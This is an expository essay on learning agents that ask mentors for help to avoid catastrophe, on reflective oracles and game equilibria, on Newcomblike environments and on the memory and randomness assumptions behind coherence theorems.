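### Mentors that always give the same answer

Researchers on safe learning study agents that can ask a mentor for help, because some mistakes are too harmful for trial and error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives the mentor a fixed policy. At each tick the agent sees an input and either acts or asks. If it asks, it learns the mentor's action for that input and receives that action's payoff. Each payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that tick, so their product is the probability of avoiding it throughout the run. The agent never observes the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

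This mentor passes the test because the current input determines its answer. An agent that always asked and obeyed would act on the current state alone. But the agent is supposed to become self-sufficient, so it keeps a record of earlier answers, and this record breaks the assumption.

For example, suppose a robot measures the thickness of ice on a scale from 0 to 1 and must decide whether to cross or go round. The mentor crosses whenever the thickness is above a fixed threshold, which the robot doesn't know. The robot uses an algorithm with two parts:

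- It keeps a weight for each candidate threshold. With some small probability it asks the mentor and reduces the weights of the thresholds that gave the wrong answer. Otherwise it picks a threshold at random according to the weights.
- It checks the action that this threshold recommends against its record. If no sufficiently similar reading in the record has the same action, it asks the mentor and adds the answer to the record.

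The robot asks if the reading is 0.62 and its record is empty. If it already has "cross" on record for a reading very close to 0.62 and its chosen threshold also gives "cross", it may cross without asking.

The paper proves that as the number of ticks $T$ grows, the agent's probability of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the fraction of ticks on which it asks goes to zero. For readings on a single scale, the gap between the two probabilities shrinks as $T^{-1/3}$ and the number of questions grows as $T^{5/6}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. A run of a million ticks then gives a gap of 0.01 and 100,000 questions.

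One condition, *local generalisation*, is that using the mentor's action for a similar input is nearly as safe as using the right action, with a loss of at most $L$ times the distance between the inputs. The agent must also know a class of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. For some classes, including thresholds, the inputs must come from distributions that aren't too concentrated.

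Without a limit on the class of policies, an agent that rarely asks for help will almost certainly fail in the worst case. Suppose the scale is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and a fair coin decides which of two actions is right in each. The right action is always safe. The wrong one is safe at the edges of a section, and its risk rises to 1 in 20,000 at the middle, which satisfies local generalisation with $L = 1$. An agent that asks 1000 questions learns the right action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. If the readings are spread evenly, its probability of surviving a million ticks is about $e^{-11}$, or less than 1 in 50,000, whereas the mentor is certain to survive.

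The paper ends with an open problem about agents that must also earn reward while their actions have permanent effects. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) solves it under similar assumptions. At each tick, the agent sees the state and decides whether to ask. If it asks, it sees the mentor's action before choosing its own. Both decisions may depend on the whole history.

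The researchers compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and makes a separate run. A robot that has fallen through the ice may be doing as well as anyone could from there, but its shortfall against the mentor's run also includes everything it could have earned by staying dry. The agent's average shortfall per tick and the rate at which it asks questions both go to zero, though slowly. If it takes $n$ numbers to describe a state, the total shortfall and the total number of questions both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ ticks. For a million ticks, that is about 32,000 questions when one number describes the state and about 530,000 when it takes ten. The agent must also see the whole state and measure distances between states perfectly, and the researchers say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

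A mentor may not be available. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers an agent that can abstain from acting instead of asking for help. If every input is far from anything familiar, such an agent has no safe way to explore, and its average loss can't be made to approach zero.

### Mentors that depend on the history

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the mentor may act at random and may consider the whole history, so the current state doesn't determine the mentor's answer. A state that includes the history determines the probabilities of the mentor's answers, and one that also includes the random draw determines the answers themselves.

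The agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world and of the mentor. To choose an action, it takes the most probable world models until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It then looks for the policy with the best worst-case value among them. Before acting on this policy, it decides whether to defer:

1. It draws one world model and one mentor model at random from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world.
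2. It defers if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin.
3. It also defers if its own worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the value of the agent's own policy is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. They also prove a safety result about any event $E$ that is easy enough to detect from the history. Let $\mu_E$ be a model that agrees with the true world until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Before $E$ happens, the agent can't tell from the evidence which of the two is true. If $\mu_E$ stays among the models the agent considers, any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses another action or defers.

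If the agent's initial probability for $\mu_E$ is $w(\mu_E)$, the probability that the agent is ever the first to cause $E$ is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million, reducing this bound to 1% requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. The agent's models must also include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and the rewards the agent actually receives must stay above some positive minimum. Even then, the mentor can cause $E$.

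The definition of the mentor also requires that the mentor's choices depend only on chance and the history that the agent also sees, so the mentor can't have private information about the world. This condition is easy to violate in practice. Suppose the room behind the right door is flooded half the time, and the mentor pushes that door only when he can't hear water. The robot, which can't hear, sees that every push on the right door has ended well. If it concludes that the door is safe and pushes it without asking, it will get wet half the time. To avoid this mistake, it has to treat the mentor's choice as evidence about the room.

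Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, replace the worst-case calculation with a threat. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers it possible that they will fall to $-L$. It defers to a mentor whenever its expected value is $-1$ or less. If $L = 999$, a probability of 0.2% that every later reward will be $-999$ is enough, because even with the best possible rewards otherwise, the value is at most

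$$0.998 \times 1 + 0.002 \times (-999) = -1.$$

The agent also sometimes hands control to a randomly chosen mentor to learn what the mentors know. At tick $t$ it starts a period of mentor control with probability $t^{-1/3}$, and the period lasts $\ln t / (6(1-\gamma))$ ticks, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, mentors still choose about 19% of the actions around tick one million, and about 3% around tick one billion.

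During these periods, the probabilities of the agent's next action depend on both the history of actions, observations and rewards and an internal state, which records which mentor is in control and for how many more ticks. The agent needs this state because it has to remember the result of a random draw.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent becomes competitive with its best mentor at almost all ticks. They also prove that if $L$ is large enough, the agent's own policy never causes an event with a short description before a mentor has caused it. Each extra bit in the description doubles the required $L$. But this guarantee blocks beneficial new events as well as harmful ones. The agent isn't computable, so it is another well-defined rule that no program can carry out exactly.

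### A coin that two agents can share

An oracle that gives random answers fails the test just as a random number generator does. If it draws a new answer for every query, it acts like the noise circuit. If it draws one answer for each possible question and repeats it for the rest of the run, it acts like a remembered coin. But an outside source can also give the same random answer to several agents.

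Suppose two robots in separate halls must each push either a left or a right door at the same time. A guard blocks the same side in both halls. The pushes succeed only if both robots choose the same side and the guard isn't blocking it. He knows the robots' rule for choosing but can't see the results of their coin tosses.

| Rule | Chance of choosing the same side | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
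| Always the same fixed side | 1 | 0 |
| Independent fair coins | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| One shared fair coin | 1 | 1/2 |

With independent coins, the robots cannot guarantee a success probability above 1/4. Suppose they push left with probabilities $p$ and $q$. They succeed with probability $pq$ if the guard blocks the right side and $(1-p)(1-q)$ if he blocks the left. The product of these two probabilities is at most 1/16, since $p(1-p)$ and $q(1-q)$ are each at most 1/4. The smaller probability is therefore at most 1/4.

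As with the forgetful robot's two pushes, separate coins can't produce both matching pairs without also producing mismatched ones.

The coin must be tossed again for each push, or the guard will learn the side from the first push. The robots could instead start identical pseudo-random generators from the same secret seed. They would then need memory but no further contact.

Aumann's *correlated equilibrium*, introduced in 1974, extends this idea to players with different interests. A device draws a set of recommendations at random and shows each player only their own. The draw is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by disobeying while the others obey.

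For example, two robots meet at a narrow doorway and can each wait or go. If both wait, each gets 6. If only one goes, it gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both go, each gets 0. The device picks "both wait", "only the first goes" or "only the second goes", each with probability 1/3.

A robot told to go knows that the other will wait, so it gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. A robot told to wait knows that the other is equally likely to wait or go, so it expects 4 from waiting and 3.5 from going. Both robots therefore obey, and each expects 5. A public coin toss that decides which robot goes would give each 4.5, and the equilibrium in which the robots randomise independently would give each about 4.67.

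Researchers who study teams of controllers with limited memory and no communication call a shared random source a *correlation device*. Its state changes at random, independently of the world, and every controller can read it. Such a device helps, for example, if the guard is replaced with a lock that keeps the last opened side shut until the other side has been opened. If the robots have no clock or memory and can't see the lock, always choosing the same side works at most once. In the long run, these robots succeed on at most a quarter of the ticks with independent coins, but on half with a shared coin flipped each tick. If each robot can remember one bit, they can alternate sides and succeed every time.

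The modeller repairs the assumption for both robots by adding the shared draw $u$ to the state, so that $a^1 = f^1(s,u)$ and $a^2 = f^2(s,u)$. Using an independent draw for each robot would preserve each one's action probabilities but give the wrong joint probabilities.

### Advice that changes with time

In complexity theory, a *machine with advice* receives an extra string, called the advice, along with its input. The advice depends only on the input's length and need not be computable.

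Jan van Leeuwen and Jiří Wiedermann adapted this to interactive machines, which keep receiving inputs and producing outputs. If one input arrives per tick, the length of the input so far equals the time. At time $t$, the machine can consult the advice for that time or any earlier time. They wanted to model computer systems in which people change the hardware and software in ways that no program in the system determines.

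Let $\alpha(t)$ be the advice for tick $t$. An agent that uses only the latest advice chooses

$$a_t = f(s_t, \alpha(t)),$$

which is a time-dependent policy. The robot with three rooms and three commands has 27 decision functions, so five bits are enough to number them. If the advice gives one of these numbers at each tick, a robot that always applies the function with that number can follow any deterministic time-dependent policy. Its own program never changes, but an observer who knows only the room sees a decision function that someone outside keeps replacing.

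Advice can also let a machine do things that no program can do alone. Suppose the advice for tick 1000 is the number of programs, among the first 1000 on some standard list, that eventually stop. This takes only 10 bits. The machine can run all 1000 programs in parallel until that many have stopped, which may take extremely long but always happens eventually. Any program still running at that point will never stop.

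Adding the clock to the state makes the action a function of the state again, though perhaps not a computable one. This works because the advice at each tick is the same whatever the agent has experienced, as when a householder reprograms a thermostat on dates fixed in advance. If the householder reprograms it because the house felt cold last night, the change depends on what has happened. The householder is then an adviser with memory, and the householder's state must be added too.

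### Kinds of oracle and their repairs

| Oracle | What fails | What repairs it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, such as a printed map | Nothing | No repair needed |
| Report on the world, such as the porter's | Nothing, if the state includes what the porter reports | Otherwise, add it to the state |
| Halting oracle | Computability, if there are infinitely many states | Adding the answer to the state makes the action computable, but not the transition rule |
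| Adviser with memory or private information | The state doesn't fix the answer | Add the adviser's memory and information |
| Mentor with a fixed policy, consulted by a learning agent | The agent's record of answers affects its action | Add the record and any random draws |
| Random answers to one agent | The state fixes at most the probabilities | Add the draw, and keep it in the state if the agent will use it again |
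| Random answers shared by several agents | The agents' actions are correlated even when the state is known | Add one common draw |
| Advice that depends on the time | The action depends on the clock | Add the clock |

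## Oracles and predictors that answer questions about the agent itself

The test for an oracle was whether the current world state fixes its answers, but it did not cover answers that depend on what the agent is about to do. Suppose the robot in the locked hall asks an oracle which door it will push next, then pushes whichever door the oracle didn't name. No definite answer can be true, whatever the modeller adds to the state.

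The problem arises because the oracle tells the robot its prediction. A silent observer who overhears the oracle can predict this robot perfectly. An obedient robot, which pushes whichever door the oracle names, has the opposite problem, because either answer would be true and nothing about the robot determines which one the oracle should give.

An agent can predict its own action without an outside adviser. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if an agent knows its own source code and everything that follows logically from it, it should also know its next action. The agent could then take a different action from the one it predicted.

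### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the contradiction by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. A query is a pair $(M, p)$. $M$ is a program that may toss coins and consult the same oracle, and that eventually outputs 0 or 1. The number $p$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Roughly, the query asks whether $M$ outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle is *reflective* if

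$$P(M = 1) > p \implies O(M,p) = 1, \qquad P(M = 1) < p \implies O(M,p) = 0.$$

If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may give either answer, with any probabilities. It makes a fresh, independent draw for each call.

Let the output 1 stand for the right door. The contrary robot $C$ sends the oracle the query $(C, 1/2)$, pushes left if the answer is 1, and pushes right if the answer is 0. A program can contain its own text by a standard technique, so $C$ can ask about itself. If the oracle answers 1 with probability $x$, the robot pushes right with probability $1-x$.

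- If $1-x$ were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time. Then $x = 1$ and the robot would never push right.
- If $1-x$ were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time. Then $x = 0$ and the robot would always push right.

Only $x = 1/2$ is left, so the robot pushes each door half of the time. The robot also fails to prove the oracle wrong, because an answer of 1 means that the probability of a right push is at least 1/2, an answer of 0 means that it is at most 1/2, and both are true.

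The same argument works for other thresholds. If the robot asks $(C, 0.8)$ and again does the opposite, it must push right with probability exactly 0.8. For the obedient robot, $x$ can be 0, 1/2 or 1, so the definition allows several reflective oracles that give different answers.

### Why such an oracle exists

It is easy to make the oracle right about one robot, but it has to be right about every program at once, including programs that query it about each other. Fallenstein and colleagues use a fixed-point argument to prove that such an oracle is possible.

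Suppose somebody guesses two sets of numbers: $q(M,p)$, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to each query, and $v(M)$, the probability that each program outputs 1. They then revise both guesses. The new $q(M,p)$ is 1 if $v(M) > p$, 0 if $v(M) < p$, and any number from 0 to 1 if the two are equal. The new $v(M)$ comes from running $M$ for a single step:

- If $M$ halts, $v(M)$ becomes its output.
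- If $M$ does an ordinary calculation that turns it into program $N$, $v(M)$ becomes $v(N)$.
- If $M$ tosses a coin, $v(M)$ becomes the weighted average of the values of the two programs that may result.
- If $M$ calls the oracle, $v(M)$ becomes a similar average, weighted by the guessed probabilities of the oracle's answers.

If a guess is one of its own permitted revisions, its $q$ describes a reflective oracle. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a guess exists under certain conditions. The main conditions are that the permitted revisions of each guess form a non-empty convex set, and that if a sequence of guesses and a sequence of their permitted revisions both converge, the limit of the revisions is a permitted revision of the limit of the guesses.

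The freedom to randomise at equality fills the gaps in the graph of revised guesses. For the contrary robot, a guess $x$ below 1/2 must be revised to 1, and a guess above 1/2 to 0. The graph therefore jumps from 1 to 0 without meeting the diagonal, where a guess equals its revision. Allowing every value at $x = 1/2$ adds a vertical line that meets the diagonal at 1/2.

### Matching pennies

In *matching pennies*, two players each show heads or tails. The first player gets 1 if the coins match, and the second gets 1 if they differ. If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's program, neither program ever finishes. A reflective oracle lets each player predict the other without running the other's program.

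Fallenstein and colleagues give each player a comparison program. Let $u(1)$ be the player's payoff from showing heads and $u(0)$ the payoff from showing tails, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The program outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(1) - u(0) + 1}{2},$$

averaged over whatever else is uncertain. This is above 1/2 exactly when heads is better, so the player asks whether it is above 1/2 and shows heads if the answer is 1.

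Suppose the players show heads with probabilities $h_1$ and $h_2$. The first player expects a payoff of $h_2$ from heads and $1-h_2$ from tails, so the first comparison program outputs 1 with probability $h_2$. Similarly, the second program outputs 1 with probability $1-h_1$. If $h_2$ were above 1/2, the oracle would make the first player always show heads. The second player would then always show tails, so $h_2$ would be 0, a contradiction. If $h_2$ were below 1/2, the same argument with heads and tails swapped would make $h_2$ equal to 1, also a contradiction. So $h_2$ is 1/2, and the same reasoning gives $h_1 = 1/2$.

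This is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. All of the randomness comes from the oracle's answers, not from either player's program.

In any game where finitely many players choose once and simultaneously from finitely many actions, agents built this way play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their queries reflectively. If a game has several equilibria, there is a reflective oracle for each. Suppose two robots score only if they push the same side. With one oracle, both always push the left side; with another, the right; and with a third, each tosses its own fair coin to choose. The oracle draws independently for each call, so unlike a correlation device, it can't give the robots a shared coin toss.

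In effect, the oracle determines which equilibrium the agents reach, but this works only if they share the same oracle. If one robot had the "left" oracle and the other had the "right" oracle, each would correctly follow its own oracle's advice and they would miss each other every time.

### The grain-of-truth problem

Players usually have to learn each other's strategies. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game end up playing approximately a Nash equilibrium if they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, respond optimally to those beliefs, and start by giving the others' actual strategies positive probability. They called this last condition a grain of truth.

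The grain-of-truth condition is hard to meet. In each round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some fixed date or until somebody defects, and to defect forever afterwards. The best response to these beliefs is another strategy of the same kind, so the players have a grain of truth. If they also consider tit-for-tat possible, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last action, the best response may fall outside the enlarged class of strategies. Each player may then do something that the other thought impossible.

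*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses the class of everything that a program with a reflective oracle can do, which includes all computable strategies. An agent that weighs every possibility in this class is itself in the class, because it can compare two actions with one query, as in matching pennies. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may choose at random. A deterministic best response also always exists, but usually no program in the class can carry it out, because the program would have to settle exact ties.

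A grain of truth isn't enough for agents to learn to play well when they don't know what game they are in. In an example from Leike and colleagues, one agent repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails in matching pennies, and the other always plays heads. The first agent wins two thirds of the time and the second wins one third, though either could win every time by exploiting the other's pattern. Each agent initially assigns high probability to worlds in which any departure from its habit brings zero reward forever, so neither tries anything else or finds out that it would go unpunished.

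*Thompson sampling* avoids this problem. The agent draws one possible world at random according to its beliefs, acts for a while as if that world were real, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this in an unknown computable environment, then for any margin $\varepsilon$, the probability that each agent's policy is within $\varepsilon$ of its best response approaches 1. The guarantee covers only histories that occur, so the agents may still respond badly to situations they never meet.

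Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, say in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because it concentrated on unknown games. They supply the missing proof for Bayesian players in known repeated games, and extend reflective oracles from two possible outputs to any finite number. They also no longer require players to know that the others are Bayesian, a condition thought necessary in the 2016 paper. They conclude that Nash equilibria arise very naturally in such games, provided it is natural to give the players a common reflective oracle. The example of the two robots with different oracles shows that this is a big qualification.

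### What remains uncomputable

No program can calculate the probabilities of a reflective oracle's answers. Suppose a program could calculate the probability of an answer of 1 to within 1/3. A new contrary robot could run this program on the query about itself, then push left if the calculated probability is above 1/2 and right otherwise. Because this robot has no randomness, the oracle must answer with probability 0 or 1, and an error of 1/3 is too small to confuse the two. The robot would therefore always contradict the oracle, which is impossible. The original robot gets only one random answer, and can't determine the probability of that answer from it.

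Leike and colleagues show that some reflective oracle is nevertheless *limit-computable*. A program can keep revising its estimates of the oracle's probabilities so that each one approaches the right value, although nobody can tell how close it is at any given time. At stage $k$, the program assigns probabilities to the first $k$ queries on a list, using only multiples of $2^{-k}$, and runs each machine for at most $k$ steps. It rejects any candidate assignment that already breaks the rules. If a candidate survives, the program extends it to the next stage, and if no extension works, it backtracks. This proves that approximation is possible, but the method is impractical because there are already about $10^{30}$ candidates at stage 10.

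Reflective oracles are also weaker than halting oracles. If a program has some probability of never producing an output, the oracle may assign that probability to either output. Any answer is therefore allowed for a program that never stops, so the oracle's answers don't reveal whether a program stops.

### Agents that predict their own actions

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for *embedded Bayesian agents*. An embedded Bayesian agent has beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, so it predicts its own actions as well as what it will perceive. Its choice can then be evidence about what similar agents will do. The agents of Leike and colleagues predict only what they will perceive, and treat their own policy as separate from the world.

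Suppose the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against a copy of itself. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. If the agent thinks that the copy will make the same choice as it does with probability $q$, then it expects

- $3q$ from cooperating, and
- $q + 4(1-q) = 4 - 3q$ from defecting.

It cooperates if $q$ is above 2/3. An agent that takes the copy's choice as given defects, because defecting adds 1 whatever the copy does.

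*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) reduces this disagreement to one term, the probability of a hidden part of the world $s$, such as the copy's choice. When evaluating an action $a$, *evidential decision theory* uses $P(s \mid a)$, while *causal decision theory* uses $P(s)$ because the action doesn't cause $s$. The paper's counterexample to evidential decision theory involves a parasite that makes people fond of cats. An evidential agent refuses to pet a kitten because petting it would be a sign of infection, even though petting it doesn't cause infection.

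In their model, an agent must also give every available action a positive probability, because $P(s \mid a)$ is undefined for an action the agent is sure it won't take. So an agent that uses predictions of itself in this way can't be certain of them while it is still deciding.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth converge to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent responds optimally to its own beliefs about the universe, including itself. They use reflective oracles to construct agents that have a grain of truth over a class containing all computable universes. The agents' initial beliefs favour universes with short descriptions. These beliefs therefore favour similarity between agents, because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

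Convergence doesn't guarantee cooperation, though, because a subjective equilibrium depends on what the agents believe about actions they don't take. The convergence theorem also doesn't extend to the objective version of the equilibrium, which uses the true similarities between the agents. No program can implement these agents exactly, because both the oracle and the weighting by shortest description are uncomputable.

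### Worlds that respond to the decision rule

A predictor can also influence an agent without telling it anything, by acting on a prediction about the agent. This violates one of the conditions of the standard theorems, which is that the world responds to the agent's action and not to the rule that chose it.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, define a *Newcomblike decision process* as a Markov decision process whose transitions and rewards can depend on the policy:

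$$s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t, a_t, \pi), \qquad r_t \sim R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}, \pi).$$

A self-driving car is a practical example. If the car chose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving, and other drivers didn't know which it had chosen, careful driving would probably look better. But once other drivers know that the car is always careful, they may cut in front of it.

The name comes from Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box, or take both that box and a transparent one. In the version of Bell and colleagues, the transparent box contains 5, and the opaque box contains 10 with a probability equal to the agent's own probability $p$ of taking only the opaque box. For any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one. But the agent's average reward is

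$$10p + 5(1-p) = 5 + 5p,$$

so the best policy is to take only the opaque box every time.

Bell and colleagues study learners that keep an estimate of each action's value, increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate, and still try every action infinitely often. They prove that if such a learner's policy converges, and its estimates become accurate for that policy, then the policy is *ratifiable*. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is among the best available to an agent that has that policy. In Newcomb's problem, only "always take both" is ratifiable, so the learner can converge only to a policy that earns 5, although another policy would earn 10.

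The absent-minded driver's one-junction test also changed a single choice while holding the rest of the plan fixed. The best plan always passed that test, but it may fail here because the environment can respond to the policy in any way. Adding the policy to the state doesn't help, because a learner that compares actions within one state still holds the policy fixed.

If transitions and rewards vary continuously with the policy, a ratifiable policy always exists, but a learner may be unable to reach it. The existence proof again uses Kakutani's theorem. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent picks one of two cities, and Death goes to each with the same probability as the agent. Surviving earns 10. The only ratifiable policy is to toss a fair coin, which is also the best policy and earns 5 on average. A learner that takes the action it estimates to be best, except for occasional experiments,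 never chooses the two cities with equal probability, so its policy can't converge. In simulations of a variant where the right mixture was 2/3 and 1/3, learners whose action probabilities varied smoothly with their estimates reliably found that mixture if they reduced their randomness slowly enough.

### A learner that may never settle

Even if a policy keeps changing, each action could still take up a stable share of the ticks in the long run. Bell and colleagues think that even these shares fail to settle in a version of rock-paper-scissors. The opponent picks each move with the same probability as the agent does, and the agent gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. Always playing the same move earns 0, the best possible result. The only ratifiable policy is to play all three moves equally often, which loses 3 points per game on average.

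Suppose the agent plays the move with the highest average reward so far, and experiments 1% of the time. It has played mostly rock for 1000 games, and paper's average has just overtaken rock's. During those games it tried scissors about five times and lost 10 points each time, for a total of −50. Now that the agent mostly plays paper, so does the opponent, and each trial of scissors wins 1 point. The average for scissors takes about 50 trials, or 10,000 games, to return to zero. The agent then switches to scissors, and rock's average takes about 100,000 games to recover from its losses during the paper phase.

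On this rough calculation, each phase lasts ten times as long as the one before. By the end of each phase, the current move accounts for about 90% of all games so far. Its share falls to 9% by the end of the next phase and to 0.9% by the end of the one after that, and then climbs back to 90%, so the frequencies never converge.

Bell and colleagues saw this kind of lengthening oscillation in five simulated runs but haven't proved that it must continue. They do prove that, for learners whose exploration falls to zero over time, any moves with a positive long-run frequency must be equally good when played all the time. Here all three moves earn 0 when played all the time, so the theorem doesn't rule out convergence.

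### Random bits that the predictor can't foresee

The effect of private randomness depends on whether a predictor knows only the agent's probabilities or also how each draw will turn out. In the comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018), Garrabrant considers matching pennies against Omega, who knows the probability $p$ that the agent will show heads but not what it will actually show. The agent wins if the coins match, so Omega shows heads if $p$ is below 1/2 and tails otherwise. The agent wins with probability

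$$\min(p, 1-p),$$

which is highest at $p = 1/2$. If Omega could also foresee the draw, the agent would never win. A pseudo-random generator is thus useless against a predictor who knows its seed, but against one who doesn't, it may work as well as a noise circuit.

In Newcomb's problem, private random bits can leave a learner worse off. According to Bell and colleagues, most versions of the problem assume that the predictor foresees the action itself with some fixed accuracy, and that the agent can't randomise unpredictably. If the accuracy is 90%, then with their payoffs, taking only the opaque box earns 9 on average and taking both earns 5 + 1 = 6. The reward depends on the action alone, so this is an ordinary decision process and a learner will take one box. But if the predictor knows only the probabilities, the learner earns 5 extra each time it randomly tries both boxes, which leads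 it to the worse policy of taking both.

Garrabrant's example was part of a dispute with a commenter called Gurkenglas about a harder use of random bits. An agent that reasons about itself by formal proof can choose $5 or $10. It may use Löb's theorem to prove that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. It then takes the $5, and the proved statement is true only because the agent never takes the $10.

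Gurkenglas suggests that the agent always leave each action an infinitely small probability $\varepsilon$ of being taken. If the agent proved that the $10 was worth nothing, it would expect $5 - 5\varepsilon$ but actually get $5 + 5\varepsilon$. The proof's conclusion would therefore be false, and acting on it wouldn't make it true.

Garrabrant objects that this is exploration, not mere uncertainty, and that an agent that really explores will sometimes do something irreversible, such as shutting itself off. The agent could explore extremely rarely and learn by simulating the worlds in which its bits came out differently, but then it has to assume that the environment doesn't also learn from those worlds. If the environment does, it may reward the agent in one world for what the agent does in another.

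They also disagree about whether the agent can assume that its expected payoff is a linear function of its probabilities, as the proposal requires. The payoff against Omega isn't linear, because it rises until $p = 1/2$ and then falls. Gurkenglas replies that "show heads with probability $p$" should count as a separate action for each $p$, which gives the right answer of 1/2. Garrabrant agrees that this is how to think about the game, but says the agent must first find out that it is in such a game, and the proposal doesn't explain how.

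In another of Garrabrant's examples, the agent and an identical twin both get nothing unless they choose the same amount. Garrabrant argues that the agent can prove both that the twin will match it and that the twin will take $5, so it gets two incompatible payoff functions. Gurkenglas has a good answer, which is that the twins have separate random bits, so neither can prove that they will choose alike, only that they almost certainly will.

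This reply assumes that the bits are separate from everything else in the world. Garrabrant thinks that promising the agent such bits gives it a causal counterfactual, a way to change its action without changing the rest of the world. A designer may be unable to make that promise. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that breaks it. After each action, the environment simulates the agent on the same history with every past reward changed to zero. It gives a reward of 1 if the simulated agent takes the same action, and −1 if it doesn't. An agent in this environment can't learn an action's value just by trying it when the bits select it, because the reward also depends on what the agent would have done after a history that never happened.

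## What results about rational agents assume about memory and chance

Several theorems describe how a rational agent must choose, or what a capable agent must know. Most restrict the agent's memory or its use of chance, sometimes only in a footnote. An agent that does not meet a theorem's restrictions can behave in ways the theorem seems to rule out.

### A theorem for agents without memory

A *coherence theorem* identifies patterns of choice that no agent with a given kind of goal could show. John Wentworth's post *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) proves one for a world without chance. At each time $t$, the agent moves from its current state to one it can reach next, and its choice may depend on the state and the time. Only the state at the final time $T$ has value.

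According to the theorem, some policies are optimal only if every final state is worth the same. These are exactly the policies whose inconsistent choices link all the final states together.

To see why, work backwards from the end. The value of being in state $S$ at time $t$ is

$$V[S,t] = \max_{S' \text{ reachable from } S} V[S', t+1].$$

An optimal policy always moves to a reachable state with the highest value. Suppose two different states at time $t-1$ both lead to $A$ and $B$, and the policy goes to $A$ from one and to $B$ from the other. The first choice requires $V[A,t] \geq V[B,t]$ and the second requires the reverse, so the two values are equal. The final states that the policy reaches from $A$ and $B$ must then have equal value too. If such equalities connect all the final states, directly or through others, then all the final values are equal. Otherwise, we can give each connected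 group its own value and rank the groups by the policy's consistent choices.

For example, an agent might be able to move to any state at every step but always stay put. Whichever state it is in, it turns down all the others, so every state would have to be the best one.

The proof refers to "the" final state that the policy reaches from $A$, which assumes that the agent has no memory of its own. An agent that remembers its route might go on from $A$ to different final states on different runs. The proof also gives $A$ a single value, regardless of how the agent got there.

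Suppose a courier robot collects a parcel from a north or a south counter, passes through a hall and ends in room A or room B. The north parcel is for A and the south parcel is for B. The modeller records only the robot's position, but the robot remembers which counter it visited. On one run it goes from the hall to A, and on another it goes from the hall to B at the same time step. A robot without memory couldn't behave this way. The robot strictly prefers the correct room on each run, but if only the final room had value, its choices would mean that A and B were equally good.

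Memory alone doesn't exempt an agent from the theorem's conclusion. If the robot cares only about the final room and knows the map, its route gives it no reason to prefer either room, so choosing A after one route and B after another is optimal only if the rooms are equally good. The courier is different because what it remembers changes the value of each room to it.

The same goes for chance. A robot that tosses a coin in the hall is optimal only if A and B have equal value. (Machina's mother, who values the toss itself, doesn't fit this setting, because the final state doesn't record the toss.)

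### Putting the past into the state

Adding the parcel to the state repairs the courier example and gives four final states. The robot assigns a value of 1 to "north parcel in A" and "south parcel in B", and 0 to the other two. Its choices in the hall are now consistent, because the hall with a north parcel and the hall with a south parcel lead to different final states.

In the comments on the post, a reader proposes generalizing this repair by copying earlier states into all later ones. In the reader's example, an agent enters a building by a front or side door, then chooses between two prize rooms. It gets three extra points for going straight, so the best policy is to enter Room A from the front door and Room B from the side door. The reader points out that if every state contains its own history, two paths can never merge, and the author agrees.

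This makes the theorem empty, because no two states can lead to the same next state, so no policy can make an inconsistent choice. Every policy is optimal for some non-trivial values, as long as there is at least one real choice. For example, if the value of a complete history is minus the number of steps that departed from the policy, then following the policy from any point avoids further deductions and is therefore optimal.

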